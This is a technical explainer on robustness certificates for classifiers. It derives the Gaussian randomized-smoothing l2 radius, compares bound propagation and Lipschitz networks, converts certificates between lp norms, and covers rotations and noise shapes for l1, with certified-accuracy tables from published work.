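# Robustness certificates beyond the l2 norm and beyond images

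## What a robustness certificate proves, and how the l2 certificate for images works

A robustness certificate is a proof that a model's output stays the same when someone alters its input within a stated limit. The model is usually a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and not spam. The limit might allow a small change to every pixel of an image, a few swapped words in a sentence, or a new value in one column of a table. The perturbation set is the set of all altered inputs that the limit allows for a given original. A certificate covers all of them, including ones that nobody has tried.

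Such proofs are needed because of adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies them. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on one family of certificates, traces their discovery to two groups that worked independently in 2013 and 2014. Researchers then proposed many defences, and others broke most of them with stronger attacks. This cycle can continue indefinitely, because the failure of one attack doesn't show that others will fail. A certificate proves that no attack within its perturbation set can succeed.

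A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, but a stable prediction can be wrong. If a model mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, that prediction may still have a valid certificate. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, add that an attacker may have altered the input before the model received it, and that the altered input can then be certified. Their extreme case is a classifier that ignores its input and always returns the same class with probability 0.75. Every input gets a certificate, but the accuracy is poor. They worry that certificates may become "security theater" for users who do not know this. This is a fair warning about how people read certificates, but it doesn't make the proofs invalid.

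Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and whose certificate covers changes up to a stated size.

### Measuring the size of a change

The lp norms are a standard family of measures for the size of a change to an image or any other input that is a list of numbers. For example, an attacker might add (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) to an image of four pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1.

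- The l0 norm counts the changed entries: 2.
- The l1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes: 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.
- The l2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length: √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- The l_infinity norm is the largest single change: 0.4.

The inputs within a given distance of the original form a ball in the chosen norm. The certified radius is the radius of the largest such ball that the certificate covers. It differs from input to input and can be interpreted only if the norm is known. Within an l2 radius of 1.0, an attacker can change one pixel value in a photograph by the full 255 brightness steps, a hundred values by 25 steps each, or a thousand by 8 steps each.

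### Gaussian smoothing, step by step

The best-known l2 certificate comes from randomized smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the certificate the form that most later work uses, after two other groups had proved weaker versions. The method runs an ordinary model, called the base classifier, on many noisy copies of the input and returns the most frequent answer. This voting procedure is also a classifier, and the certificate applies only to it, not to the base classifier.

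The noise is Gaussian, drawn independently for each coordinate of the input with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The procedure certifies one input as follows.

1. Draw a small batch of noisy copies (Cohen and colleagues used 100), run the base classifier on them and note which class wins. This is only a guess at the winner.
2. Draw a much larger fresh batch, typically 100,000 copies, and count how often the base classifier returns that class. Reusing the first batch would bias the count in the winner's favour.
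3. Turn the count into a lower confidence bound on p_A, the probability that the base classifier returns this class under the noise. The usual choice is the Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact method for counts of yes-or-no trials. With a failure probability of 0.001, the bound comes out above the true p_A in at most one run in a thousand.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the class together with the radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), with the bound in place of p_A. Otherwise abstain.

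Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, measured in standard deviations from the mean, below which a fraction p of the distribution lies. It is 0 at p = 0.5 and about 2.33 at p = 0.99.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and the bound on p_A is 0.99. Then R = 0.5 × 2.326 = 1.16, and no change with an l2 norm below 1.16 can alter the winner of the vote. With a bound of 0.9 the radius falls to 0.64, and with 0.6 it falls to 0.13. The full formula, R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), also uses p_B, the probability of the runner-up. Most people assume the worst case, in which the runner-up takes every remaining vote, and this gives the shorter formula above.

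The Gaussian bound depends only on the probability of the vote and the size of the change, not on the model's architecture or the actual value of the input (*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, 2026). This is the main attraction of smoothing, since the base classifier can be as large as one likes. In practice, the choice of base classifier still matters a great deal. A network trained only on clean images tends to misread noisy ones, which lowers p_A and makes the certificates shrink or vanish. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) show that certified accuracy falls sharply when the base classifier is trained without noise. They count this dependence as one of the method's two main practical burdens, along with the number of runs.

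Increasing the noise level σ enlarges the certified radius for a given p_A, but it also obscures the image, which lowers p_A. In the 2019 experiments on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes, the smoothed classifier was right on 67% of unaltered images at σ = 0.25 and on 44% at σ = 1.0.

### Where the formula comes from

Suppose an attacker shifts the input x by δ. The cloud of noisy copies around x then moves to x + δ without changing shape. We know only that the base classifier returns the winning class, A, on at least a share p_A of the original cloud. The worst case is the classifier that meets this condition but returns A least often on the shifted cloud. If even that classifier returns A on more than half of the shifted cloud, so does the real one.

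That worst classifier assigns label A to a set of noisy images that holds p_A of the probability in the original cloud and as little as possible in the shifted one. To build this set, we start with the images where the original cloud is densest relative to the shifted cloud, and keep adding images in that order until the set holds p_A of the original cloud's probability. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) describes the least robust model as one that assigns the label where the probability of sampling is high around the clean input but low around the perturbed one. This construction is optimal by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to tell two distributions apart.

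For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, the ratio of the densities at a point z depends on z only through δ·(z − x), which measures how far z lies from x in the direction of the shift. The points where the ratio exceeds a given threshold therefore all lie on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The worst classifier labels a half-space with such a boundary as A and the rest as something else.

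The rest takes place along a single line. The half-space holds p_A of the original cloud, so its boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. The centre of the shifted cloud is closer to the boundary by the length of the shift, ‖δ‖₂, and so the half-space holds a share

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

of the shifted cloud. This exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is the certified radius.

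In the example with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the boundary lies 1.16 away. The worst classifier gives A 91% of the votes after a shift of 0.5 and 63% after a shift of 1.0, and the vote is tied at 1.16.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that the result is tight. The half-space classifier is consistent with everything known about the base classifier, and its vote changes just outside the radius R. Nobody can therefore certify a larger ball, or any larger set containing the ball, without knowing more about the base classifier than its vote probabilities. A real network is rarely the worst case, so its vote may well survive changes larger than R. Tightness also means that the region Gaussian smoothing can certify is exactly an l2 ball. Certificates for other shapes need a different argument or different noise.

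### The cap that sampling puts on the radius

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the procedure uses a lower bound estimated from n noisy copies of the image. A finite sample never justifies a bound of 1, which would make the radius infinite. When the classifier assigns all n copies to the same class, the best lower bound at failure probability α is α^(1/n). With α = 0.001 and n = 100,000, this is 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.81. At these settings, the procedure can return a radius of at most about 3.8σ, even for a classifier that assigns every image to the same class.

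Taking more samples raises the cap on the certified radius very little. Ten thousand samples give a cap of 3.20σ, and a million give 4.35σ. Cohen and colleagues say that reaching 4σ takes roughly 100,000 samples, but this is a rounded figure, and the actual number is about 218,000.

The cap is useful for checking published results. Plots of certified accuracy against radius drop abruptly to zero at the cap, and any claim beyond it is worth checking. For example, the 2019 paper's summary of ImageNet results lists σ = 0.5 as the best noise level for radius 2.0, but with 100,000 samples σ = 0.5 cannot certify any radius beyond 1.91. The entry looks like a mistake, probably for σ = 1.0.

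Sampling also takes most of the computing time. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph. Predicting without a certificate is much faster. With only 100 noisy copies, the smoothed classifier answered in 0.15 seconds, though it abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. The longer run produces a certificate that holds with high probability, but sampling error or floating-point rounding can still make it wrong.

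### Two ways to certify without sampling

Bound propagation works on the network itself, computing limits layer by layer on every value the network can take for inputs in the perturbation set. The simplest version, interval bound propagation (IBP), gives each neuron one lower and one upper limit. If one input lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, then a neuron that computes twice the first minus the second must lie between 0.5 and 1.1, and the next layer starts from that interval. When the lower limit on the winning class's score is above the upper limit on every other score, no input in the perturbation set can change the answer. This guarantee is deterministic. However, separate intervals don't capture which values can occur together, so the limits grow looser with every layer, and the method may fail to certify an input that is robust. Exact methods avoid this looseness,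 but for networks with the common ReLU activation the exact problem is NP-complete, and as of 2019 such methods had not scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations. Bound propagation also usually needs certified training, which aims for good certificates as well as accuracy.

A third family bounds the network's Lipschitz constant L, the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. If the top score leads the runner-up by a margin M, the prediction is certified within an l2 radius of M/(√2·L). The √2 appears because an attacker can lower one score while raising the other. With L = 1 and a margin of 1, the radius is 0.71, which takes a single run of the network to compute. Multiplying the constants of the separate layers gives a value for L, but on an ordinary network that value is so large that the radius is near zero. Designers therefore build layers with a constant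 of 1, mostly out of orthogonal matrices, which preserve length. Brau and colleagues compared the two kinds of network on one small photograph. The ordinary network's margin of 10.2 disappeared within a distance of about 0.07, while the Lipschitz-bounded network had a certified radius of 0.24. The attention layers of transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and no transformer has yet reached certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

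Smoothing is related to this family. Applying Φ⁻¹ to the smoothed probability of a class gives a function with Lipschitz constant 1/σ, whatever the base classifier is, and Brau and colleagues rederive the 2019 radius from that fact in two lines.

### Why l2 and images came first

Gaussian noise is rotationally symmetric, meaning its density depends only on the Euclidean distance from the centre. The result of the argument above therefore depends only on the l2 length of the shift, not its direction, and gives a short formula that can be used directly.

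Images also suited the method. Every image in a dataset has the same number of coordinates, each coordinate is a number that can move slightly in either direction, and a noisy photograph is still recognisably a photograph. None of this holds for sentences, which vary in length and whose words can't meaningfully have 0.3 added to them. A higher-resolution image can also take more noise per pixel before its subject disappears, which allows a larger σ and a larger radius. In 2019, smoothing was the only certified defence anyone had made work on full-resolution ImageNet, which greatly helped its reputation.

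The most prominent results on large photographs are for the l2 norm, but certificates exist for other norms too. An interval of fixed width around every pixel is an l_infinity ball, so bound propagation was developed largely for that norm, and certified training for l_infinity is its own line of research. When Cohen and colleagues surveyed the field in 2019, they described the certified set as often an l2 or l_infinity ball. Within smoothing, Lecuyer and colleagues proved an l1 guarantee, using Laplace noise, before the tight l2 theorem appeared.

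### l2 certified accuracy on ImageNet in 2026

The largest single gain in certified accuracy after 2019 came from denoising the noisy copies before classifying them. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) puts a diffusion model, a generative network trained to remove noise from images, in front of a standard classifier. Without retraining either part, this method certified 71% of images at radius 0.5, 14 points above the previous best. The same proof applies because the denoiser and classifier together form a base classifier.

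Most later work has improved how the denoiser and classifier work together. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained one network to do both denoising and classification, and certified 64.0% of 500 images at radius 0.5. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, fine-tuned the classifier on the denoiser's most misleading outputs and reached 74%, which seems to be the best published figure at this radius. But they tested only 100 images, so the standard error is more than 4 points, and the lead over the 71% reported in 2022 could be luck. Comparisons are also difficult because a good part of any reported figure evidently comes from the strength of the base classifier. When these two groups reran the 2022 method with classifiers they chose themselves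 and did not fine-tune, they got 61% and 62%.

The best current results without sampling come from a Lipschitz-bounded network with two billion parameters, described in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). They keep every weight matrix orthogonal throughout training and replace convolutions with simple shifts of the image features, which let them build much larger networks than earlier Lipschitz-bounded work. At radius 36/255, or about 0.14, LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 41.2% and classifies 57.0% of unaltered images correctly. That certified accuracy is half a point above the best predecessor, which was trained with extra generated images. A second model, trained separately for radius 1, has a certified accuracy of 22.4%, up from 14.2% in earlier Lipschitz-bounded work, and classifies 41.0% of unaltered images correctly.

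| Work | Type of guarantee | Certified at l2 radius 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | high probability | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Carlini and colleagues | high probability | 71% | – | – |
| Lei and colleagues | high probability | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | high probability | 74% | 64% | 40% |
| Hu and colleagues | deterministic | – | 22.4% | – |

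At radius 1, smoothing certifies more than twice as many images as the best Lipschitz network. Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unfit for security-critical uses, and that lowering this chance takes many more samples. The second claim is doubtful. With 100,000 samples, cutting the failure probability from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the largest certifiable radius only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ, and Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy hardly changed as they varied this probability. The objection that smoothing takes too much computation is harder to answer. The strongest model of Lei and colleagues, which they built partly for speed, still needs 1 minute and 41 seconds per image with 100,000 samples, while a Lipschitz certificate needs one pass through the network.

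## Stating what the adversary may change, and testing whether an l2 certificate already covers it

All the certified accuracies above apply only to changes that are small in l2 distance. Real attackers are seldom limited to such changes. A spammer rewrites sentences, and a slight tilt of the camera changes nearly every pixel of a photograph. So before choosing a method, a defender has to write down what the attacker can do and check whether an l2 certificate already covers it.

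### Writing down a perturbation set

In most published work, the perturbation set S(x) of an input x contains everything within some distance ε of x. The distance need not be Euclidean. Brau and colleagues define robustness for any measure of distance between inputs, including the number of edits that separate two sentences. Some sets don't come from a distance, so the defender lists the allowed changes directly. For example, a loan applicant may overstate an income but has no reason to understate it, whereas a distance is the same in both directions.

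The set of allowed changes should contain every change that a real attacker can make, because an attacker needs only one working change outside it. Cullen and colleagues point out that this also applies to the choice of norm, because an attacker who faces a certificate in one norm can look for changes that are small in another. But the set shouldn't be much larger than the attacker's real options, because the model has to give the same answer for every change in the set, which lowers its accuracy.

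The right answer must also stay the same across the set. Allowing one inserted word in S(x) is reasonable for a spam filter but not for a classifier of film reviews, because inserting "not" before "good" reverses the correct label. A model certified over that set gives both reviews the same label, so it is wrong about one of them. For numerical inputs, the data can be checked quickly for this problem. If two inputs with different labels lie a distance D apart, balls around them with a radius above D/2 overlap, and no classifier can be both correct and certified at that radius on both inputs. Few papers report such distances. Cullen and colleagues complain that a user learns very little from a radius of 2 alone, since every other input in the dataset might lie within that distance of the certified one, or none might.

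Finally, some known method must be able to bound the model's behaviour over the set. The set of all pictures that a person would still call a cat meets the other two requirements, but nobody can write it in a form that a proof can use. People therefore settle for a simpler set and accept that some attacks fall outside it, which is largely why lp balls are so common.

| Input | What an attacker might do | Natural perturbation set | Certificates available |
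|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Add a faint pattern to the whole picture | l_infinity or l2 ball | Bound propagation, Lipschitz-bounded networks, smoothing |
| Images | Rotate, shift or brighten the picture | A range of angles, distances or brightness levels | Smoothing over the transformation |
| Text | Swap, insert or delete words or characters | All texts reachable through a synonym list, or within a given edit distance | Bound propagation over the synonyms; smoothing with random deletions or substitutions |
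| Audio | Add a quiet sound | l2 or l_infinity ball around the waveform, often with the limit in decibels | Mostly smoothing |
| Tables | Misreport some of the columns | The values that each column under the attacker's control can take | Exact methods for decision trees; smoothing with noise suited to each column |

### Checking the set against the l2 ball

A certificate for one set also covers every subset of it. The easiest option is therefore to check whether S(x) fits inside the l2 ball that Gaussian smoothing already certifies. If the longest change in S(x), measured in l2, is below the certified radius R, no new certificate is needed.

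If the longest allowed change exceeds R, the Gaussian vote alone can't determine whether the prediction is robust, because the l2 certificate is tight. The defender then needs either a different kind of noise or more information about the model.

An l2 certificate with radius R is also an l1 certificate with radius R. Let δ be the attacker's change. Squaring the sum of the absolute values of its entries gives the sum of their squares plus nonnegative cross terms, so ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁. Every change with an l1 norm below R therefore also has an l2 norm below R. The two norms are equal when the attacker changes a single entry, so the l2 certificate can't give a larger l1 radius.

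An l2 certificate of radius R also covers l_infinity perturbations, but only up to radius R/√d, where d is the number of entries in the perturbation δ. Each entry adds at most ‖δ‖∞² to the sum of squares, so ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞. The two sides are equal when the attacker changes every entry by the full allowance. The limits on pixel brightness don't rule this out, because a black pixel can still get brighter.

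The l0 norm counts changed entries but doesn't limit how far each one moves, so the limit has to come from the data. If every value lies between 0 and 1, changing k entries gives a perturbation with an l2 norm of at most √k. A certified l2 radius of 0.5 doesn't cover every possible change to even one entry. A radius of 2 covers any change to three entries, such as the red, green and blue values of a single pixel.

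*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) notes that an l2 radius R gives an lp radius of R/d^(1/2 − 1/p) for norms between l2 and l_infinity. Cullen and colleagues give a rule for any pair of norms. An lp radius r is also an lq radius r if q is smaller than p, but it shrinks to r · d^(1/q − 1/p) if q is larger. An l_infinity certificate of 8/255 therefore gives an l2 radius of only 8/255, or about 0.03. Converting a radius from one of these two norms to the other and back divides it by √d.

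### The numbers for R = 0.5

The loss in converting an l2 certificate to l_infinity depends on how many entries the input has. The table converts an l2 radius of 0.5 for four kinds of input. CIFAR-10 is a benchmark of 32×32-pixel colour images in ten classes.

| Input | Entries d | √d | l_infinity radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table row with 20 numerical columns | 20 | 4.5 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 55.4 | 0.0090, or 2.3/255 |
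| One second of audio at 16,000 samples per second | 16,000 | 126.5 | 0.0040 |
| ImageNet photograph | 150,528 | 388.0 | 0.0013, or 0.33/255 |

On ImageNet, the resulting l_infinity radius is a third of one brightness step. An ordinary image file stores brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255. If the attacker must submit such a file at the network's own resolution, the smallest change to a pixel value is one full step, so the only file within the radius is the original and the l_infinity guarantee is empty. Covering an l_infinity radius of one step requires an l2 radius above 1.52.

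The attacks that researchers study most are much larger. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) report in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that changes of 8 and 16 steps have received significant attention in computer vision. Covering 8/255 on ImageNet takes an l2 radius of 388 × 8/255 ≈ 12.2. With 100,000 samples, the largest certifiable radius is 3.81σ, so σ must be at least 3.2, although pixel values only range from 0 to 1.

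Noise of this size is over three times the distance from black to white. Averaging blocks of 16 × 16 pixels would reduce it to 0.2, but would also shrink a 224 × 224 photograph to a 14 × 14 thumbnail. The minimum σ of 3.2 suffices only if the base classifier gives the same answer on all 100,000 noisy copies. With a bound of 0.99 on p_A, σ would have to be 5.2.

Blum et al. and Kumar et al. both proved that other noise distributions do little better in high dimension. Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023) surveyed the field in *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* and found plenty of theory about this problem but little work that tried to fix it.

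### When conversion is good enough

Converting l2 certificates has worked well for small l_infinity changes to small images. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained the base classifier on adversarial examples aimed at the smoothed classifier, certified it in l2 and divided the radius by √d. For l_infinity changes of up to 2/255 on CIFAR-10, which require an l2 radius of 0.435, they certified 68.2% of images and correctly classified 86.2% of unaltered images. Methods built for l_infinity had certified fewer images at the time, 50.0% with interval bound propagation and 53.9% with the best single network certified by a convex relaxation, a tighter form of bound propagation.

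The 68.2% is for the best of all their models, some of which had extra training on ImageNet or on 500,000 more unlabelled images. Blum and colleagues report 60.8% for the best Salman model without extra data, and they raised this to 62.6% with a different adversarial training method. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) reports 61.4% for a later training method, compared with 47.8% for training on Gaussian noise alone.

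Blum and colleagues needed a certified radius of 0.435 and used σ = 0.12, for which the largest certifiable radius is 0.457. An image can be certified at the radius they needed only if the base classifier misclassifies at most three of 100,000 noisy copies.

Direct methods have since caught up. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) combine interval bounds with adversarial training and reach 65.08% certified accuracy at radius 2/255. They also list results for SortNet, a specialised architecture with a Lipschitz constant of 1.

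| CIFAR-10 model | Route to l_infinity | Certified at 2/255 | Unaltered images correct (2/255 model) | Certified at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues, extra data | conversion | 68.2% | 86.2% | about 25% |
| Salman and colleagues, no extra data | conversion | 60.8% | 82.1% | about 24% |
| Blum and colleagues | conversion | 62.6% | 78.8% | – |
| Melis and colleagues | direct | 65.1% | 79.2% | 35.8% |
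| SortNet | direct | 56.9% | 67.7% | 40.4% |

The conversion figures at 8/255 are the l2 results of Salman and colleagues at radius 1.75, which is just above the 1.74 required.

At 2/255 the direct method leads conversion by only 2.5 points without extra data, and its guarantee is deterministic. The conversion figures predate the diffusion denoisers that later raised l2 results on ImageNet, so a rerun with a modern denoiser would probably close this gap. At 8/255 the direct methods lead by 11 to 16 points, and conversion is a poor choice. Blum and colleagues suggest 70% as the minimum acceptable for a security-critical task, which no model in the table reaches, even at 2/255.

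Conversion certifies a smaller share of full-size photographs, and there are fewer direct results to compare it with. Salman and colleagues report 38.2% certified accuracy at 1/255 on ImageNet, and 54.6% accuracy on unaltered images. They rounded the required l2 radius from 1.52 down to 1.5, so the certified figure is strictly for 0.99/255. The largest images in Melis and colleagues' direct results are the 64 by 64 pixel images of TinyImageNet, of which they certify 28.19% at 1/255.

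For any other case, the defender can multiply the l_infinity limit by √d and look up the certified accuracy at the resulting l2 radius. The best certified accuracy on ImageNet at an l2 radius of 2.0 was 40%, and that radius covers an l_infinity limit of 1.3/255. If the attacker controls only k entries, √k replaces √d. An attacker confined to a square of 32 × 32 pixels in an ImageNet photograph controls 3,072 values, so an l2 radius of 0.5 covers an l_infinity limit of 2.3/255, the same as on CIFAR-10. The conversion also loses little for a table with a handful of numerical columns, because √d is small, provided that the columns have sensible scales and the attacker can't change the categories.

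### Why rotations and shifts escape lp balls

Moving a picture slightly sideways doesn't change what it shows, but it is a very large change in every lp norm. Take an image of 224 × 224 pixels whose left half is black and whose right half is white. A shift by one pixel turns a full column from one colour to the other. This changes 672 values across three colour channels by 1 each, so the l2 length is √672 ≈ 25.9 and the l_infinity size is 1, the largest possible. If the edge had a fifth of the contrast, the shift would still measure 5.2 in l2 and 51/255 in l_infinity. Real photographs contain many edges, and a rotation by one degree moves points near the border by about two pixels.

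For comparison, Salman and colleagues certified only 17% of ImageNet images at an l2 radius of 3.5. For the black and white image, a certificate with R = 0.5 covers a shift of about one fiftieth of a pixel.

Enlarging the ball until it contains the shift doesn't help. A ball with a radius of 26 also contains every image in which the attacker has repainted 224 pixels of their choice. That is enough for a patch of about 15 × 15, which could hide a small object or add one. To certify a one-pixel shift this way, the defender would need a model whose prediction stays the same under all of these changes. Yet the rotated versions of an image form only a curve through this ball, and the angle alone determines each point on it.

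It makes more sense to state the limit as a range of angles and to certify that. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, did this by randomly rotating the image instead of adding noise to its pixels. Rotating a digital image requires interpolating between pixels and rounding the results, so rotating by 10 degrees and then by 5 doesn't give quite the same pixels as rotating by 15. The smoothing proof assumes that the attacker's change only shifts the distribution of randomly rotated copies, which is only approximately true with interpolation. Fischer and colleagues therefore bound the interpolation error. They offer three versions of the defence, whose guarantees are heuristic, distributional or specific to an individual image, and only the last is a certificate in the sense used here.

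Before smoothing, researchers certified simple geometric changes with deterministic methods, but *GSmooth* (2022) describes these methods' performance on realistic datasets as unsatisfactory. It adds that the first smoothing methods handled only transformations with convenient mathematical properties. More complex changes had no scalable certificate.

The l2 certificate is still useful for rotations. *TSS* (2020) covers the curve of transformed images with many small l2 balls. The defender rotates the image to a series of closely spaced angles, certifies each rotated copy with Gaussian smoothing and checks that they all get the same class. If every image on the curve is within the smallest certified radius of one of these copies, the certificate covers the whole range of angles. This can take a lot of computation. For the black and white image and a radius of 0.5, neighbouring angles can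 be no more than about 0.03 degrees apart, so each degree requires roughly thirty full smoothing runs.

The same proof handles combined attacks. Suppose the attacker rotates the image, adds up to b₀ to the brightness of every pixel and then makes a further change with an l2 length of at most r. Let M be the largest l2 distance from a rotated image to the nearest certified copy. The defender adds Gaussian noise to the pixels, with standard deviation σ, and also varies the brightness of the whole image at random, with standard deviation σ_b. The prediction is safe if

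R > √((M + r)² + (σ·b₀/σ_b)²).

On an ImageNet photograph, a brightness change of 0.1 has an l2 length of 38.8, far beyond any radius that Gaussian pixel noise has certified. If smoothing uses pixel noise with σ = 0.5 and also shifts the brightness randomly with standard deviation σ_b = 0.2, the same change adds only 0.25 under the square root, because the random shifts change the image in the same way as the attack.

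## Choosing the smoothing noise to fit the norm

Random brightness shifts worked in the last example because they changed the photograph in the same way as the attack. Matching the noise to the lp norm can similarly help. An l2 certificate also holds for l1 at the same radius, but a different kind of noise often gives a larger l1 radius on the same input. However, each new noise distribution needs its own proof, because the argument for Gaussian noise relied on the worst-case classifier having a flat boundary, and for most other noise the boundary isn't flat.

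In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) gave two general methods for deriving robustness certificates and worked out which noise suits each norm.

### The growth function

The base classifier gives an answer other than the winning class in a region that holds a share 1 − p_A of the cloud of noisy copies. When an attacker changes the input by v, more of the cloud may fall in that region. The growth function G(p, v) is the largest share of the moved cloud that such a region can hold, if all we know is that it held a share p of the original cloud. With q for the noise distribution and U for the region,

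G(p, v) = sup { q(U − v) : q(U) = p }.

The certificate holds if G(1 − p_A, v) is below one half for every change v in the perturbation set. For Gaussian noise, G(p, v) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ‖v‖₂/σ), so G(1 − p_A, v) reaches one half exactly when ‖v‖₂ equals the l2 radius given earlier.

For other noise, G is hard to compute because the worst region, which the Neyman–Pearson lemma still identifies, can have an awkward shape. The level set method of Yang and colleagues divides the noise distribution into surfaces of constant density, computes how much of each surface lies in the worst region, and adds up the results to get the exact growth function. The method is only practical when the surfaces are very symmetrical, such as spheres or cubes, and it usually produces a table of radii instead of a formula.

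Their differential method applies to more distributions. Let γ(p) be the fastest rate at which a region holding a share p can grow, per unit of change in the attacker's norm. To overturn the vote, the attacker has to raise the share of other answers from 1 − p_A to one half, and each small gain dp costs at least dp/γ(p). The certified radius is therefore at least

R = ∫ dp/γ(p), taken from 1 − p_A to 1/2.

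Uniform noise draws each coordinate independently between −λ and λ, so the noisy copies fill a cube with sides of length 2λ. If the attacker moves the cube a small distance r along one axis, a fraction r/(2λ) of it falls outside the original cube. Splitting the same l1 distance over several axes never increases this fraction. So γ is 1/(2λ) for every p, and R = 2λ(p_A − 1/2).

In general, this method gives only a lower bound on the true radius, but the bound is exact for the l1 formulas below. For image-sized inputs, the two methods give almost identical radii wherever both apply.

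### Which shape of noise is best

For noise spread evenly over a region S, the attacker's gain from a small move is the volume of the moved region that lies outside S. This gain depends on the size of S's projection along the direction of the move. Among regions of a given volume, the best one minimizes the attacker's largest gain over all allowed moves.

In two dimensions an l1 attacker does best by moving along an axis. A square of area 1 with sides parallel to the axes uncovers new area at a rate of 1 per unit of movement. The rate is 1.13 for a disc of the same area and 1.41 for a diamond, the shape of the l1 ball itself. As the number of coordinates grows, the rate rises toward 1.65 times the cube's for a sphere and 2.72 times the cube's for the l1 ball.

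Yang and colleagues proved that the best shape is the Wulff crystal of the attacker's norm. The term comes from physics, where it means the shape that minimises a crystal's surface energy. The Wulff crystal is a cube for l1 and a sphere for l2. For l_infinity it is a rhombus in two dimensions, a rhombic dodecahedron in three, and in higher dimensions a polytope too complicated to sample from easily. A sphere approximates this polytope to within a constant factor and gets closer to optimal as the dimension grows. Gaussian noise, whose level sets are spheres, is therefore a sensible choice for l_infinity as well, although another theorem in the paper severely limits what any noise can achieve there.

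The optimality theorem also covers non-uniform noise. Among well-behaved symmetric densities whose level sets enclose the same volumes, the one with level sets shaped like the Wulff crystal has the smallest growth rate at p = 1/2. This rate is relevant when the base classifier returns the right class on barely more than half of the noisy copies. The theorem doesn't show which noise is best for inputs where a clear majority of copies get the right class.

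### Three kinds of noise against an l1 attacker

The table shows the difference in l1 radii at equal noise strength, σ = 0.5. This corresponds to λ = 0.87 for uniform noise and to a scale b = 0.35 for Laplace noise, whose density falls off as exp(−|z|/b) in each coordinate.

| Noise | l1 radius | p_A = 0.6 | p_A = 0.7 | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.99 | Cap with 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
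| Uniform | 2λ(p_A − 1/2) | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Gaussian | σΦ⁻¹(p_A) | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 1.16 | 1.90 |
| Laplace | −b ln(2(1 − p_A)) | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 1.38 | 3.14 |

Uniform noise gives the largest radius at p_A = 0.7 and the smallest at 0.99 because of how fast the attacker gains votes under each kind of noise. When the vote is nearly tied, the rate per unit of l1 change is 0.58 under uniform noise, 0.80 under Gaussian noise and 1.41 under Laplace noise. When only 1% of the copies get another answer, the rate is still 0.58 under uniform noise but falls to 0.05 under Gaussian noise and 0.03 under Laplace noise. Gaussian and Laplace noise have long tails, and an attacker who starts with a region far out in a tail gains very little from a small move. The optimality theorem compares only the rates at a tie, where uniform noise has the lowest rate.

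In practice the defender also chooses σ. Uniform noise requires the smallest majority of correct predictions whenever the target radius is below about 1.5σ. To certify an l1 radius of 2 with σ = 1.75, for example, the base classifier must return the right class on 83% of noisy copies under uniform noise, 87% under Gaussian noise and 90% under Laplace noise. A defender who can add only a little noise, but whose classifier is almost always right under it, would do better with Laplace noise. The three kinds of noise may not be equally hard for a network to handle at the same σ, so only experiments can settle the choice.

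### l1 certified accuracy

Yang and colleagues trained networks at many noise levels and reported the best certified accuracy at each radius. Some networks also had stability training, which penalises a network when its outputs on a noisy image and the clean original differ. The Laplace rows show the earlier state of the art.

| Dataset | Noise and training | l1 radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
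|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Laplace | 48% | 40% | 26% | 19% | 14% |
| ImageNet | Uniform | 55% | 49% | 42% | 33% | 25% |
| ImageNet | Uniform, stability training | 60% | 55% | 48% | 43% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10 | Laplace | 61% | 39% | 16% | 7% | 3% |
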